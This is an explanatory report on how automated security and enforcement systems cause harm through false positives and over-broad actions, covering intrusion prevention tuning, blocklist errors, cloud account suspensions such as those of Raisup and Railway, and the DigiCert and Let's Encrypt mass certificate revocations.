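Administrators usually find these mistakes by running the system for a while in simulation mode, which records matches without blocking anything. NIST advised organisations to start with only a few devices and keep their blocking features off, partly because a new installation can produce enough false positives to overwhelm the staff who sort them.

On the example network, a day of simulation would produce a list of 1,099 sessions. If a few programs caused most of the 1,000 mistakes, administrators could correct the rules for those programs and remove most of the mistakes within days.

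The main drawback is that attacks get through during the trial. Thirty days of simulation on that network would let through about 3,000 attacks that the system could have stopped. But a short trial can miss the monthly maintenance job or the year-end accounts. Organisations can reduce the number of attacks that get through by leaving their existing defences on during the trial.

Simulation tests only whether the system identifies the right traffic to block. An inline system in this mode can still overload, as Cloudflare's firewall did in 2019. Testing on a copy of the traffic avoids that danger but does not show whether the system can keep up when it runs inline.

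Administrators don't have to switch every rule to blocking at once, because most systems let them choose an action for each type of alert. Suppose the example network's signatures fall into two groups:

| Signatures | Attacks matched | Legitimate sessions matched | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 60 | 6 | 91% |
| Broad | 39 | 994 | 4% |

If only the narrow signatures block, the network stops 60 per cent of attacks and wrongly blocks six sessions a day instead of 1,000. The broad signatures still raise 1,033 alerts a day. Checking these at five minutes each would take 86 hours, more than ten people's working day, so staff would leave many unread. Axelsson cites studies of power stations and factories which suggest that operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

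New signatures can undo earlier tuning. Levine (2019), in *Intrusion Prevention System Signature Management Theory*, warns that using, tuning and maintaining signatures can harm an organisation's normal traffic. NIST advised loading each update on one test device first, watching it briefly and being ready to switch off individual signatures. It made an exception for emergencies, such as a new attack that is already causing damage and nothing else can stop. Using an untested signature may well be the lesser risk then, but such a signature is also the most likely to contain a mistake.

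NIST still lists its 2007 guide as the final version and has retired a later draft revision. The advice on testing is still sound, but the guide also warned that network systems cannot find attacks inside encrypted traffic, and most web traffic is now encrypted. Many organisations have an inline device decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. Some programs accept only their own service's certificate and refuse such a connection, so inspection can break them even if the system never blocks anything.

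### Exceptions, expiry and waiting

An exception makes the system ignore a match that administrators know to be harmless. NIST recommends keeping exceptions narrow, such as by exempting one type of traffic from one trusted server. An attacker who takes over that server can still send that type of traffic freely, but exempting the whole server would give the attacker far more freedom. Old exceptions also stay in place after they are no longer needed unless somebody regularly checks the list.

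Some systems block an address only temporarily, which limits the harm from a mistake that nobody reports. A wrongly blocked customer might lose access for ten minutes instead of a day. However, a real attacker can return when the block ends, though one who can easily change address doesn't need to wait. Short blocks therefore suit most automatic decisions, and administrators can extend one after looking at the evidence.

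Knowing what is on the network also helps. NIST says that these systems typically stop an attack whether or not it could succeed. If an organisation has no Apache web servers, a signature for an attack on Apache protects nothing and may still block legitimate sessions. The organisation can switch such signatures off with almost no loss of protection, provided that its list of its own software is correct.

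Another approach is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is expensive because few users are attackers, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies for how long to wait before responding.

Requiring two separate detections before blocking a session could greatly reduce wrongful blocks. If each detection had a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and their errors were unrelated, the example system would wrongly block about one session a day and still stop 98 attacks. But a signature that wrongly flags the payroll program will flag it again a second later, so a repeat of the same alert adds almost no evidence. Waiting for a second detection also gives an attacker more time, which matters most in attacks that spread from machine to machine within minutes.

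### When a blocklist covers the whole web

An organisation can tune its own equipment, but many systems also rely on blocklists that somebody else maintains. A blocklist works like a set of signatures that match addresses, and one wrong entry can affect everyone who uses the list.

In January 2009, Google's search engine put the warning "This site may harm your computer" beside results that led to websites on its list of sites known to install malicious software. On 31 January, somebody updating the list entered "/" as an address, which matched every address on the web. From 6:30 to 7:25 a.m. Pacific time, Google attached the warning to almost all search results worldwide, according to Gaither (2009) in *Google mistakenly warns that search results ‘may harm your computer’*. People who clicked on a result got a warning page instead of the website.

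Google's on-call staff restored the earlier file. Because Google released updates in stages, each user saw the problem for only about 40 minutes, according to eWeek's *Human Error Caused Google Glitch*. The staged release doesn't appear to have helped Google catch the error early, since the warnings still reached users around the world.

Google promised stronger checks on the file. Even a simple check, such as refusing any entry that matched a short list of well-known websites, would have been enough. This is the known-good test that antivirus vendors use, applied to addresses.

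Microsoft made a similar mistake on 2 September 2026, through a classifier rather than a typing error. Safe Links, the part of Microsoft's Defender service for its office software that checks links in emails and Teams messages, began treating links to Google Search as malicious. It blocked them even when they opened in an outside browser. The fault lasted about seven and a half hours, until 10:17 UTC, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware*.

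Microsoft blamed inaccurate threat detection and said it would review how it classifies web addresses. It did not say how many customers were affected, but it labelled the incident an advisory, which suggested to TechSpot that the fault was fairly contained. People could presumably still search on Google directly, so the block was more a nuisance than an outage. The timing may also have limited the disruption, since the fault began at about 02:45 UTC, when it was night in Europe and evening in the United States.

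Google corrected a far larger error in less than an hour, probably because its staff only had to restore an old file. Microsoft had to correct a classification and wait for the fix to spread through its systems.

Both companies had flagged some of the most widely used addresses on the internet, so many people could notice and complain. A small shop that lands on the same kind of list may not find out until its sales fall. In 2009 the nonprofit StopBadware, which worked with Google on the criteria for the list, gave site owners a way to ask for removal. That helped owners listed by mistake, but only after they had discovered the problem.

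### Defences against floods of traffic

In a distributed denial-of-service attack, many machines flood a service with traffic so that real users cannot reach it. The defence has to discard or redirect the flood and let legitimate traffic through. It faces the reverse of the base-rate problem because most of the traffic is hostile.

Suppose a website receives 100 million requests during an attack, 99 million of them hostile, and a crude filter blocks 95 per cent of the hostile requests and 5 per cent of the legitimate ones. The filter correctly blocks about 94 million requests and wrongly blocks 50,000, so its precision is above 99.9 per cent, even though it turns away one legitimate request in 20 and lets nearly five million hostile ones through. Precision is almost always high in a flood, so it is a poor measure of the harm to users. The false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate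 requests blocked, measures that harm directly.

A defence can also worsen the effects of an attack without mistaking legitimate users for attackers. On 30 July 2024, an attack on Microsoft's cloud service Azure triggered the company's protection against floods of traffic. The Stack reported that Microsoft's early findings suggested an error in setting up those defences had "amplified the impact of the attack rather than mitigating it".

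The problem was in Azure Front Door and Azure's content delivery network, which carry web traffic between users and the services behind them. Customers saw errors, timeouts and long delays. SC Media's *Nearly 10-hour Azure outage caused by DDoS attack, says Microsoft* lists Azure's web hosting and the portal where customers manage their systems among the affected services. Some parts of Microsoft 365 also failed, including its administration centre and Entra, which handles sign-ins. Email, Teams and file storage stayed available, according to Help Net Security.

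The outage lasted about eight hours by Microsoft's times, 11:45 to 19:43 UTC, not the nearly ten hours in SC Media's headline. Microsoft described the customers who lost service only as a subset.

Microsoft did not immediately identify the error. According to Urgent Communications, the company's account suggested that its first network changes to handle the attack had "side effects", and it then switched to a different approach. If that early account is right, Microsoft's systems correctly recognised an attack, but its response caused part of the damage. In that case, better detection would not have helped. The useful precaution would have been to rehearse the response under heavy traffic, since faults in it may not appear under normal load.

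## Cloud accounts suspended by abuse and fraud systems

A cloud provider's abuse system can suspend a customer's whole account and cut off access to the customer's backups, whereas firewalls and intrusion prevention systems block particular connections.

### From signals to suspension

Criminals put fake login pages on rented servers or use them to mine cryptocurrency, which means running heavy calculations that earn digital money. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and related threats, advises hosting companies to start checking at sign-up by verifying some of each new customer's details. After that, a provider can watch for several kinds of signal:

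- payment, such as a customer with no payment history whose spending suddenly jumps
- usage, such as many new servers that all run at full load
- reports from outsiders, for instance about a phishing page
- leaked credentials, such as a customer's access keys on a public website

A typical system combines the signals into a risk score and acts when the score passes a threshold. The best threshold depends on two costs. Let p be the probability that the account is abusive, A the harm an abuser would do while a person reviews the case, and C the harm from suspending a legitimate customer. Suspending at once does less expected harm than waiting if:

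p > C ÷ (A + C)

If a cryptocurrency miner would waste $1,000 of computing while the provider reviews the account, and a wrong suspension would cost a small customer $9,000, the provider should be at least 90 per cent sure before it suspends the account. If a wrong suspension would cost a large customer $1 million, the provider should be about 99.9 per cent sure. A single threshold for all customers is therefore too strict for some or too lenient for others. The provider bears much of the cost of leaving a miner running, in unpaid bills and complaints, while the customer bears most of the cost of a wrong suspension, so a provider that considered only its own losses would suspend accounts too readily.

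The scope of a suspension varies. Under Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, Google can suspend one project, which holds the resources for a particular application, or a person's access to all their cloud projects. It can also disable the person's entire Google account, including services such as Drive and Photos. Suspending a billing account stops everything that account pays for. A project that stays suspended for nine months goes on a list for deletion.

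### Raisup's two lockouts

Raisup was a two-person AI start-up that ran its whole business on DigitalOcean's cloud servers. On 29 May 2019 it created ten servers in quick succession to process data, and all ten ran at close to full load. Less than two hours later, DigitalOcean's system for detecting cryptocurrency miners locked the account and powered everything down, according to a statement the company published the following week.

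DigitalOcean had safeguards to stop the system acting against customers in good standing. One of the main safeguards checked payment history, but Raisup was running on credit and had no clear history. The system also used payment history to detect fraud, so the lack of a clear history could both make Raisup look suspicious and leave it without that safeguard.

Raisup replied to the notice within 13 minutes. A staff member unlocked the account 12 hours later but forgot to mark its heavy processor use as approved, and the system locked it again after three more hours. A second staff member reviewed the case 29 hours later, did not recognise the mistake, and refused to reopen the account, partly because an older account had used the same login key.

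Nicolas Beauvais, Raisup's technical chief, complained on Twitter that the company had lost its servers and a year of database backups. A DigitalOcean co-founder intervened within an hour, according to The Register's *DigitalOcean drowned my startup!* (2019). According to the times DigitalOcean gave, Raisup had been able to use its account for only about three of the previous 49 hours.

DigitalOcean said it had not destroyed anything, and Raisup regained access to its backups along with its account. However, Raisup had kept the record of its data-processing progress in a server's memory. The shutdown erased that record, so Raisup had to start the processing again.

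Human review prolonged this outage. DigitalOcean said that most appeals come from genuine abusers, and a reviewer who sees mostly abusers can easily mistake a legitimate customer for one. The software had also flagged the account twice, though both times for the same reason.

### Appeals from a locked account

In June 2018, Google's automated systems reported suspicious activity on a Google Cloud customer's project and switched everything off without warning. The customer's software monitored hundreds of wind turbines and scores of solar plants in eight countries, according to 9to5Google's *Google Cloud establishes new polices to prevent & delay suspensions, increasing support*. The customer, who remained anonymous, understood that Google would delete the project unless his company resolved the problem within three business days. He wondered what would have happened if the person whose card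 paid for the service had been on leave.

Google apologised on 2 July, as eWeek reported, and announced new rules later that month. According to The Register's *Google Cloud Platform reins in bot-driven account suspensions* (2018), established customers on offline billing would no longer face automatic suspension for fraud, and those who paid online would get five days to fix a problem. For everyone else, a second person would review the case before suspension. Google also corrected its warning email, which had threatened deletion in 3 days instead of 30.

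Problems with notice and appeals have continued. SSLMate, a company that helps customers manage website certificates, lost access to Google Cloud once in 2024 and twice in autumn 2025. *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (2025), a post on agwa.name by SSLMate's owner, Andrew Ayer, describes his attempts to restore access. In 2024 Google told him to write from the email address linked to the account, but his message bounced because Google had disabled that address. Support staff then asked for project identifiers that he could see only by logging in.

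Ayer received no notice of that first suspension and discovered it late because only his customers saw the errors. In 2025 he appealed on a Friday and got an automatic email on Sunday that extended the suspension to all his cloud access. Google restored most of it on Monday, shortly after his post reached the front page of the technology forum Hacker News, and never told him the reason.

Google's instructions are similarly circular, telling the owner of a disabled Google account to contact support by logging in to that account. Google Cloud asks customers who appeal what caused the problem, how they fixed it and whether somebody had broken in. In an unverified forum post, *Project suspended for alleged crypto mining*, a customer complained that the suspension had hidden the logs he needed to find out. In another, *Project Suspended for "Hijacked Resources"*, a customer said that Google's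 notice did not identify the credentials or resources involved.

These details matter even when the software is right about the abuse, because the account's owner may be the victim. In 2016 CareSet lost its Google cloud services for a day after a configuration error let outsiders misuse some of its sites. Its representative, Mr Trotter, admitted the error to Fortune (2016) but said Google's message had been unclear and unhelpful. Google says cryptocurrency mining also usually follows a break-in.

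Raisup, SSLMate and CareSet all regained access soon after complaining publicly. Publicity may not have been the reason each time, but Fortune reported that Google became more helpful to CareSet after learning of Trotter's blog post. Customers without an audience may wait longer, and their cases are less likely to become known.

### Railway's eight-hour outage

On 19 May 2026 Google Cloud suspended the main account of Railway, a company that runs applications and databases for developers. Railway spent about $2 million a month with Google, according to The Stack, and had 3 million users, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026).

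Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, give Railway's version. Automated checks began failing at 22:10 UTC, and nine minutes later staff had found the cause. (The report puts the suspension itself at 22:20, which conflicts with its own timeline.) Google restored access to the account at 22:29, but the outage lasted about eight hours because reopening the account did not restart what had run under it:

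| Time (UTC) | State of Railway's systems |
|---|---|
| 22:29 | Account open, servers stopped, disks inaccessible |
| 23:54 | All disks ready, network still down |
| 01:38 | Network carrying traffic again |
| 02:47 | GitHub, which many users log in through, began limiting Railway's requests |
| 04:00 | Dashboard and login working, some applications still down |
| 06:14 | Recovery complete enough for staff to switch to monitoring |

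GitHub's limit was itself an automatic protection. Railway's systems had lost their stored data and were retrying many requests at once, so the recovery looked like a flood of traffic.

The suspension also cut off applications that did not run on Google's computers. Railway hosted some on its own machines and some with Amazon. These kept running, but the systems that directed visitors to them got the routes from a program in the Google account. Those systems failed stale, using stored copies of the routes, until the copies began to expire at 22:35. Visitors then got error pages.

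Railway had spread its databases over several data centres, which protects against a fire or a power cut but not against the suspension of the account that controls them all. The suspension of Railway's account also took down its users' services. InfoQ reported that users could not download their database backups during the outage because the dashboard was down.

It is still unclear why Google suspended Railway. Railway says that Google did so incorrectly, as part of an automated action against many accounts, and did not contact individual customers first. But TechRadar reported that Google had warned the affected customers and was responding to a surge in cryptocurrency mining. Railway runs other people's programs, so some of its users might have been mining, but neither company has published evidence of that. If they were, the software detected real abuse, and the error was shutting down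 millions of other people's applications to stop it.

The Railway case shows that a large, established customer could still have its entire account suspended automatically. It does not show that Google broke its 2018 promise, because neither company has said how Railway paid or whether Google suspected fraud.

### The Entra lockouts of April 2025

Sign-in services can lock out individual employees in much the same way. Microsoft's Entra ID, which many organisations use, can flag accounts whose passwords seem to have leaked. In April 2025 it mistakenly flagged accounts in many organisations.

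On 18 April Microsoft found that its internal logs contained some users' refresh tokens, which keep a program signed in so that its user doesn't have to keep entering a password. The logs should have held only information about the tokens. Microsoft cancelled the tokens as a precaution. That alone would only have required people to sign in again, but the procedure also generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked. Microsoft gave this explanation in a support statement and said it had no sign that anyone had misused the tokens.

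Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) reprints the statement and describes one administrator's experience. At 05:00:42 UTC on 19 April, a Microsoft application called MACE Credential Revocation appeared in his organisation's system, and within about a minute it had cancelled his sign-ins. He later found that Microsoft Teams had blocked him because of the supposed leak, and he unblocked the account by resetting his password. Microsoft's service status page listed no problem with Entra.

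In its statement, Microsoft dates the alerts to 20 April, a day later than this administrator's logs do, and does not give the number of affected accounts. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that some administrators heard other explanations, and Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* attributes the problem to the new application. The two explanations are compatible if Microsoft used the application to cancel the tokens.

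In effect, Microsoft's risk system treated a precaution as evidence of a break-in. Some administrators could tell the alerts were probably wrong because the flagged accounts had unique passwords, but the accounts stayed blocked until somebody cleared the risk.

### Cloudflare's storage outage of February 2025

An employee's mistake, not an automated decision, caused Cloudflare's outage of 6 February 2025. The employee was handling a routine report of a phishing site on R2, Cloudflare's file storage service, and should have disabled only that site or the storage area that held it. Instead, they disabled the R2 Gateway, the program that handles every request to the service, and all R2 customers lost access to their files for 59 minutes.

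Cloudflare (2025) blamed the incident mainly on missing controls in the tool, and also on the operator's training. The Gateway ran in one of the company's internal accounts, which the abuse system could not distinguish from customers' accounts. A check stopped staff from accidentally blocking Cloudflare's own web addresses, but did not stop them from disabling a product. An employee handling a complaint about one site could therefore disable storage for all customers.

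The outage began at 08:14 UTC, two minutes after the mistake. Staff identified the cause at 08:42, and at 08:46 they tried to switch the Gateway back on with their internal administration tool, but it was also down because it depended on R2. They had to call in a team with deeper access to the systems, and service returned at 09:13, so more than half of the outage came after staff had identified the cause.

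R2 lost no stored files, but the products that relied on it failed to differing degrees. Stream, the video service, could not accept or play videos. Some log deliveries lost up to 13.6 per cent of their data. Cache Reserve, which keeps extra copies of web pages in R2, fetched the pages from customers' servers instead, so visitors saw no errors.

Cloudflare has since blocked the disabling of products in its internal accounts. It also removed the option from the screen where staff review abuse reports until it can add better safeguards, and planned to restrict such actions to a smaller group of senior staff and require a second person's approval for unusual ones. The block is probably the strongest of these measures, because a second person can make the same mistake if the screen doesn't show what the action will cut off.

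The tool let one person take an action far larger than the problem. An AI agent with the same tool could do the same, even after judging the phishing report correctly. A human made every decision in this incident, so it is not evidence that software judges abuse badly.

### Speed, secrecy and smaller measures

Providers have good reasons to act fast. A cryptocurrency miner slows down other customers on the same machines, and a phishing page can collect passwords for as long as it stays up. Delay can also increase the account owner's bill, because Google holds customers liable for charges that result from poorly secured resources.

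In October 2026, Railway faced the kind of abuse that fraud systems are meant to prevent, when attackers broke into systems that held its customers' access keys. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reported that the stolen keys led to roughly $740,000 of unauthorised AI use. Cooper (2026), in *Security Disclosure*, reported that Railway had asked AI providers to revoke all the keys.

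Revoking a key stops a thief from using it and leaves the customer's servers and databases running, but any feature that depends on the key fails until the customer installs a new one. Railway had also paused all new releases while it investigated, which may have made it harder for some customers to install new keys.

Advance notice is harder to justify when the provider suspects a criminal, who could keep mining cryptocurrency during a five-day warning period. Google accepted that risk in 2018 for established customers, who have more to lose and are less likely to be frauds. But a long payment history shows only that the owner is trustworthy, and someone who stole the owner's password may be using the account.

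Providers also have reason to keep their detection methods secret, since a cryptocurrency miner who learns the threshold can stay just below it. That doesn't justify a suspension notice without details. A miner learns nothing new from a message that a named server has run at full load since Tuesday, but an honest customer can use it to explain the load or find an intruder.

Smaller measures could reduce the harm from a wrong verdict without leaving the abuse alone:

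| Measure | What it stops | What the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke one key | Anyone using that key | Everything that doesn't depend on it |
| Limit processor use and block new servers | Most of the gain from mining | Existing services, possibly slower |
| Disconnect one server | Phishing or attacks from that server | Other servers, unless they depend on it |
| Stop all servers but let the owner read data | All activity on the servers | Logs and backups |
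| Suspend the whole account | Everything | Only copies held elsewhere |

Limiting processor use on Raisup's ten new servers would have protected DigitalOcean's other customers and kept Raisup's databases running. Small measures like this can fail against an intruder who controls the owner's login and can create new servers or steal the backups. The provider may then have to suspend the whole account and verify the owner before restoring access.

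Customers have asked for such a middle course. The unverified 2026 forum post *What if Gmail went down for 7+ days* accepted that Google had to stop malicious traffic, but asked for limited administrator access, a timetable for the review and a named person in charge of it. DigitalOcean considered some similar reforms after the Raisup case. Two people would have to agree before a final refusal, and the customer would get a reasoned reply instead of a template. Staff would review flagged accounts more than 90 days old instead of letting software shut them down automatically.

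Nobody outside the providers can tell how often these systems are wrong. DigitalOcean's statement and Google's rules and announcements on suspension give no error rates, such as the share of suspensions that the company later reverses. Even that share would leave out legitimate customers who gave up and include some abusers who persuaded the company to restore their accounts. Most known cases are ones that someone publicised, so they show how much harm a wrong suspension can do but not how common wrong suspensions are.

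Google advises customers to give every project more than one owner, so that disabling one owner's account doesn't suspend the project. The extra owner doesn't help if Google suspends the project itself or the billing account. To prepare for those suspensions, a company needs a recent backup with another provider and has to know how to run its service from that copy.

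## Certificates revoked in bulk because the rules require it

A certificate authority often has no choice about revoking a certificate, whereas a cloud provider decides for itself when to suspend a customer. Industry rules list the faults that require revocation and give the authority either one day or five days to carry it out. In July 2024 DigiCert had to revoke 83,267 website certificates because its software had left out an underscore. This was separate from Defender's deletion of DigiCert's root certificates in 2026. In 2020 Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, deliberately missed the deadline for revoking more than a million certificates.

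### Why browsers rely on the rules

A browser checks that a bank's certificate traces back to an authority the browser trusts, and that the bank's server holds the matching private key, a secret number that nobody else should have. Before issuing a certificate, the authority has to check that the applicant controls the domain name. If it does this badly, a criminal could get a certificate for the bank's address and impersonate the bank.

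A browser accepts certificates for any website from any authority on its list, so one careless authority can put everyone whose browser trusts it at risk. From February 2024 to August 2025, an authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare uses, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina apparently wanted them for internal tests. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports no evidence of abuse. Only people whose software trusted Fina were exposed.

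Visitors to a website can't inspect the authority that issued its certificate, so browser makers do it for them. Browser makers and certificate authorities write common rules, the Baseline Requirements, in a voluntary body called the CA/Browser Forum. Browser makers can stop trusting an authority that breaks the rules, which makes its certificates useless on the web.

Revocation, which cancels a certificate before it expires, used to work poorly against criminals. The security researcher Helme (2020) called it "totally broken" against an attacker who controls the victim's connection, because the attacker can also block the browser's check for revocation. Ordinary visitors, whose connections were not under attack, did see an error page, so revocation stopped honest websites more reliably than it stopped attackers.

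Firefox has since closed much of that gap. According to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025), it downloads a compact list of revoked certificates and updates it every 12 hours, so it no longer has to query the certificate authority during each connection. Better checking also makes visitors more likely to lose access to a site that misses a replacement deadline.

### One day or five

The deadlines depend on the fault. The main ones appear in the CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026), in a text dated August 2026 that the Forum published for review before it took effect:

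| Fault or event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The customer asks in writing for revocation | 24 hours |
| The customer never authorised the original request | 24 hours |
| Somebody else has the private key, or could easily compute it | 24 hours |
| The authority cannot rely on its check of the domain | 24 hours |
| Somebody misused the certificate | 5 days |
| The certificate contains inaccurate information | 5 days |
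| The customer seriously broke its agreement with the authority | 5 days |
| The authority broke the rules in some other way when issuing it | 5 days |

Under the rules, certificate authorities should revoke within 24 hours if they can, even for faults that allow five days. The separate deadlines date from a 2018 ballot that Wayne Thayer of Mozilla proposed and two certificate authorities endorsed (CA/Browser Forum, 2018).

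Under the rules, an authority should also consider how revocation will affect customers and visitors when it chooses a date. But the date must fall within the deadline, so an authority with 24 hours to act can only choose a time within those 24 hours. Certificates that last a few days are exempt, because they expire soon anyway.

### DigiCert's missing underscore

A customer can prove control of a domain by adding a record to its entry in the DNS, the internet's address book. DigiCert gives the customer a random value, then looks up the domain and checks that the value is there (DigiCert, 2024). In one version of this test, the random value becomes the name of a subdomain, and the rules require an underscore before the value.

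DigiCert's old software added the underscore. When the company began rebuilding its systems in 2019, one path through the new software neither added it nor checked for it, according to Rowley's incident report *DigiCert* on Mozilla's public bug tracker. In June 2024, engineers simplified the code and fixed the fault without knowing it existed. In July a researcher started asking about underscores. Support staff kept asking for the serial number of a faulty certificate, and the company did not begin a full review of the code until 27 July.

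DigiCert told customers that the security risk was practically negligible because a random value was extremely unlikely to match an existing subdomain. A commenter on the report pointed out that DigiCert had misunderstood the rule. The underscore is required because some services let the public create subdomains but reserve names that start with an underscore. Without the underscore, an attacker could ask DigiCert for a certificate for such a service's domain, register the random value as an ordinary subdomain and pass the test.

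The customer probably owned the domain for most of the 83,267 certificates. DigiCert knew it was revoking too many, because some customers had included an underscore anyway. But its records did not show which customers had done so, and certificates that fail a domain check must be revoked within 24 hours.

The days that followed went like this, in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert reports the fault publicly |
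| 29 July, 22:36 | It has a list of affected certificates and gives customers 24 hours |
| 30 July, 11:33 | It learns that a customer has gone to court |
| 30 July, 19:01 | The court temporarily forbids revocation |
| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert delays revocation for everyone, to 120 hours |
| 1 August | Staff give up sorting urgent requests from ordinary ones |
| 3 August | DigiCert revokes the last of the website certificates |

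The customer was Alegeus Technologies, and the order covered 72 certificates, fewer than one in a thousand. The rest of the delay was DigiCert's decision. *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), a separate report on the delay, describes pleas from customers who ran critical infrastructure. DigiCert consulted browser makers and concluded that some of these customers had exceptional circumstances.

At first DigiCert refused all requests for more time without recording the reasons, so it had no list of the customers who most needed it. Once it accepted some requests, other customers rushed to claim the same treatment. Reviewing the claims took longer than the delay itself, so DigiCert gave the extra days to all 6,807 customers except those who had already finished.

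DigiCert's systems could have revoked every certificate in about an hour and a half, but customers needed more time, partly because many did not know about the problem. Some mistook the warning email for phishing, and some resellers did not pass it on. DigiCert also put a notice in its management console, which helped only customers who logged in. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) issued an alert on the evening of 30 July, warning of temporary disruption to websites and services.

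DigiCert and a commenter also disagreed about when the 24 hours began. DigiCert counted from when it had the serial numbers, about 20 hours after its public report. The commenter argued that the period starts when the certificate authority learns of the fault. On that reading, customers would have had less than four hours between the email and the deadline, even if the period were counted from the public report.

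### Let's Encrypt's unrevoked million

Domain owners can publish a CAA record that names the authorities allowed to issue certificates for their domains. An authority must check this record shortly before issuing a certificate. On 29 February 2020, Let's Encrypt found that when a certificate covered several domains, its software sometimes rechecked the record of only one.

Let's Encrypt (2020) reported that the fault affected 3,048,289 of about 116 million active certificates. About a million were duplicates, because sites that renewed most often were most likely to be affected. The deadline for revoking the certificates was 03:00 UTC on 5 March.

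Let's Encrypt asked for an exemption. The fault could have caused real harm only if a domain owner had forbidden Let's Encrypt from issuing certificates after it had already issued one, and somebody had then requested another within about a month. Mozilla replied that it does not grant exceptions. A certificate authority that thinks revocation would do more harm than good has to make that decision itself, explain it publicly and accept that auditors will record the breach.

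Let's Encrypt revoked 1,711,396 certificates by the deadline and left 1,336,893 in place, according to jaas in *Let's Encrypt*, the bug-tracker thread where its staff reported progress. Nearly all of those it revoked had already been replaced. It gave priority to 445 others, whose domains had records that forbade it to issue. These were the most likely to be a real problem and made up about one in 6,850 of the certificates due for revocation.

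Let's Encrypt argued that revoking the remaining certificates could have left visitors less safe. Scans showed that about 65 per cent of those certificates, some 870,000, were still in use. Let's Encrypt expected people who met the error pages to search for a way round them, and the top search result for Firefox's error message explained how to switch off revocation checks. Few people would switch the checks on again.

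Staff then checked twice a week for certificates that owners had replaced, and revoked those. By 27 March, 685,234 were left, and by 29 May there were none. The last ones would have expired around then anyway, because Let's Encrypt's certificates last 90 days.

| | Let's Encrypt, 2020 | DigiCert, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Affected certificates | 3,048,289 | 83,267 |
| Deadline | 5 days | 24 hours |
| Revoked on time | 56% | None, by DigiCert's account |
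| Last certificate gone | After about 3 months | After about 5 days |

### A correct verdict that still does harm

Perfect detection would not have changed the outcome in either case. The authorities had correctly identified certificates that broke the rules, and the rules required them to revoke those certificates. An AI agent that enforced the rules flawlessly would have taken the same websites offline faster.

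What determines the harm is simple arithmetic:

hours offline = hours needed to replace the certificate − hours of notice

If a site replaces its certificate by the time the old one is revoked, visitors notice nothing. If a hospital needs three days to replace its certificate and gets one day's notice, its website is unreachable for two days. A faulty antivirus update, by contrast, comes with no notice.

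The benefit of meeting the deadline varied widely between certificates. It was close to zero for most Let's Encrypt customers, but the missing underscore was a real security hole for services that let the public create subdomains. The same deadline applies to both because an authority usually cannot tell them apart in a day, and because it has an interest in finding its own mistakes harmless. DigiCert called the risk negligible, which is a good reason not to leave that judgement to the authority.

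### The case for and against exceptions

Google's team for trusted certificates in Chrome said it could not grant DigiCert exceptions to rules that the whole Forum had agreed on, though it did not demand that DigiCert revoke the certificates on time. It accepted that customers faced real difficulties, and left the company to weigh the risks and report publicly on the delay. But it worried that delay was becoming routine. DigiCert had missed a five-day deadline in an unrelated incident in May 2024, which it also reported to Mozilla.

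The main argument against exceptions is that an operator that can get more time by asking has little reason to prepare, so the next incident produces more requests. The rush of claims at DigiCert is fairly strong evidence for this. One commenter went further and argued that DigiCert should have revoked everything first and told customers afterwards. That would have met the deadline but broken a great many websites.

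Operators have a serious case too. DigiCert said that some of its customers in telecommunications, cloud services and health care could not replace their certificates in a day without interrupting critical services. Large organisations may use the same certificate on many machines, and some need approval before changing them. Interruptions affect people who had no part in the certificate authority's mistake. Cutting patients off from a hospital system for two days seems unlikely to protect them from a flaw that nobody is known to be using against that system.

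Tim Callan of Sectigo, a rival certificate authority, wanted DigiCert to ban customers who used the courts to block a revocation. DigiCert answered that it could not punish people for exercising their legal rights. It also declined at first to promise never to delay a revocation again. By the time it asked to close the report in 2025, it was telling customers it would not go beyond the deadlines.

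The CA/Browser Forum kept the deadlines, but in July 2025 its members passed *Ballot SC-089* (2025), which requires every authority to have a plan for mass revocation and test it each year. Twenty-nine authorities and all three software makers that voted were in favour, and one authority abstained. Since 1 December 2025, authorities have had to declare publicly that they have such a plan. According to the wording in *Mass Revocation Plans*, they can keep the plan itself private but must show it to their auditors.

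Mozilla already had a similar requirement for authorities that Firefox trusts. An earlier idea was to revoke some customers' working certificates at random as a test. In *MRSP 3.0*, a public discussion of Mozilla's policy, one authority objected that its contracts did not allow this. It said that if browser makers wanted to end delays in revocation, they should announce that they would remove any authority that delayed, starting with the first case.

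A plan helps the certificate authority find certificates and warn people faster, which DigiCert badly needed, but it does little for a customer who still has to install the new certificate by hand.

### Replacing certificates without a person

Let's Encrypt's customers replaced more than 1.7 million certificates within 48 hours of its announcement. Most of them used software that requests and installs certificates through a standard protocol called ACME. DigiCert's customers struggled to replace a twentieth as many certificates, and most of them did not use such software.

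Ordinary automation was not enough because the software renews on a schedule, typically some weeks before a certificate expires, and cannot detect that the authority is about to revoke it. More than a million Let's Encrypt certificates were not replaced by the deadline, even though the organisation had built its service around automation. DigiCert also found that some customers with automation could not replace their certificates within 24 hours.

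Let's Encrypt therefore proposed a signal that software could read, and it grew into an extension of ACME called ARI, for renewal information. It works in four steps:

1. The website's software regularly asks the authority when it should renew each certificate.
2. Normally the answer is a period shortly before the certificate expires.
3. If the authority has to revoke the certificate, it changes the answer to now.
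4. The software fetches and installs a new certificate, and the authority can revoke the old one without anybody noticing.

Nobody has to read an email or decide whether it is genuine. Replacing a certificate takes roughly as long as the interval between the software's checks, so a 24-hour deadline is easy to meet.

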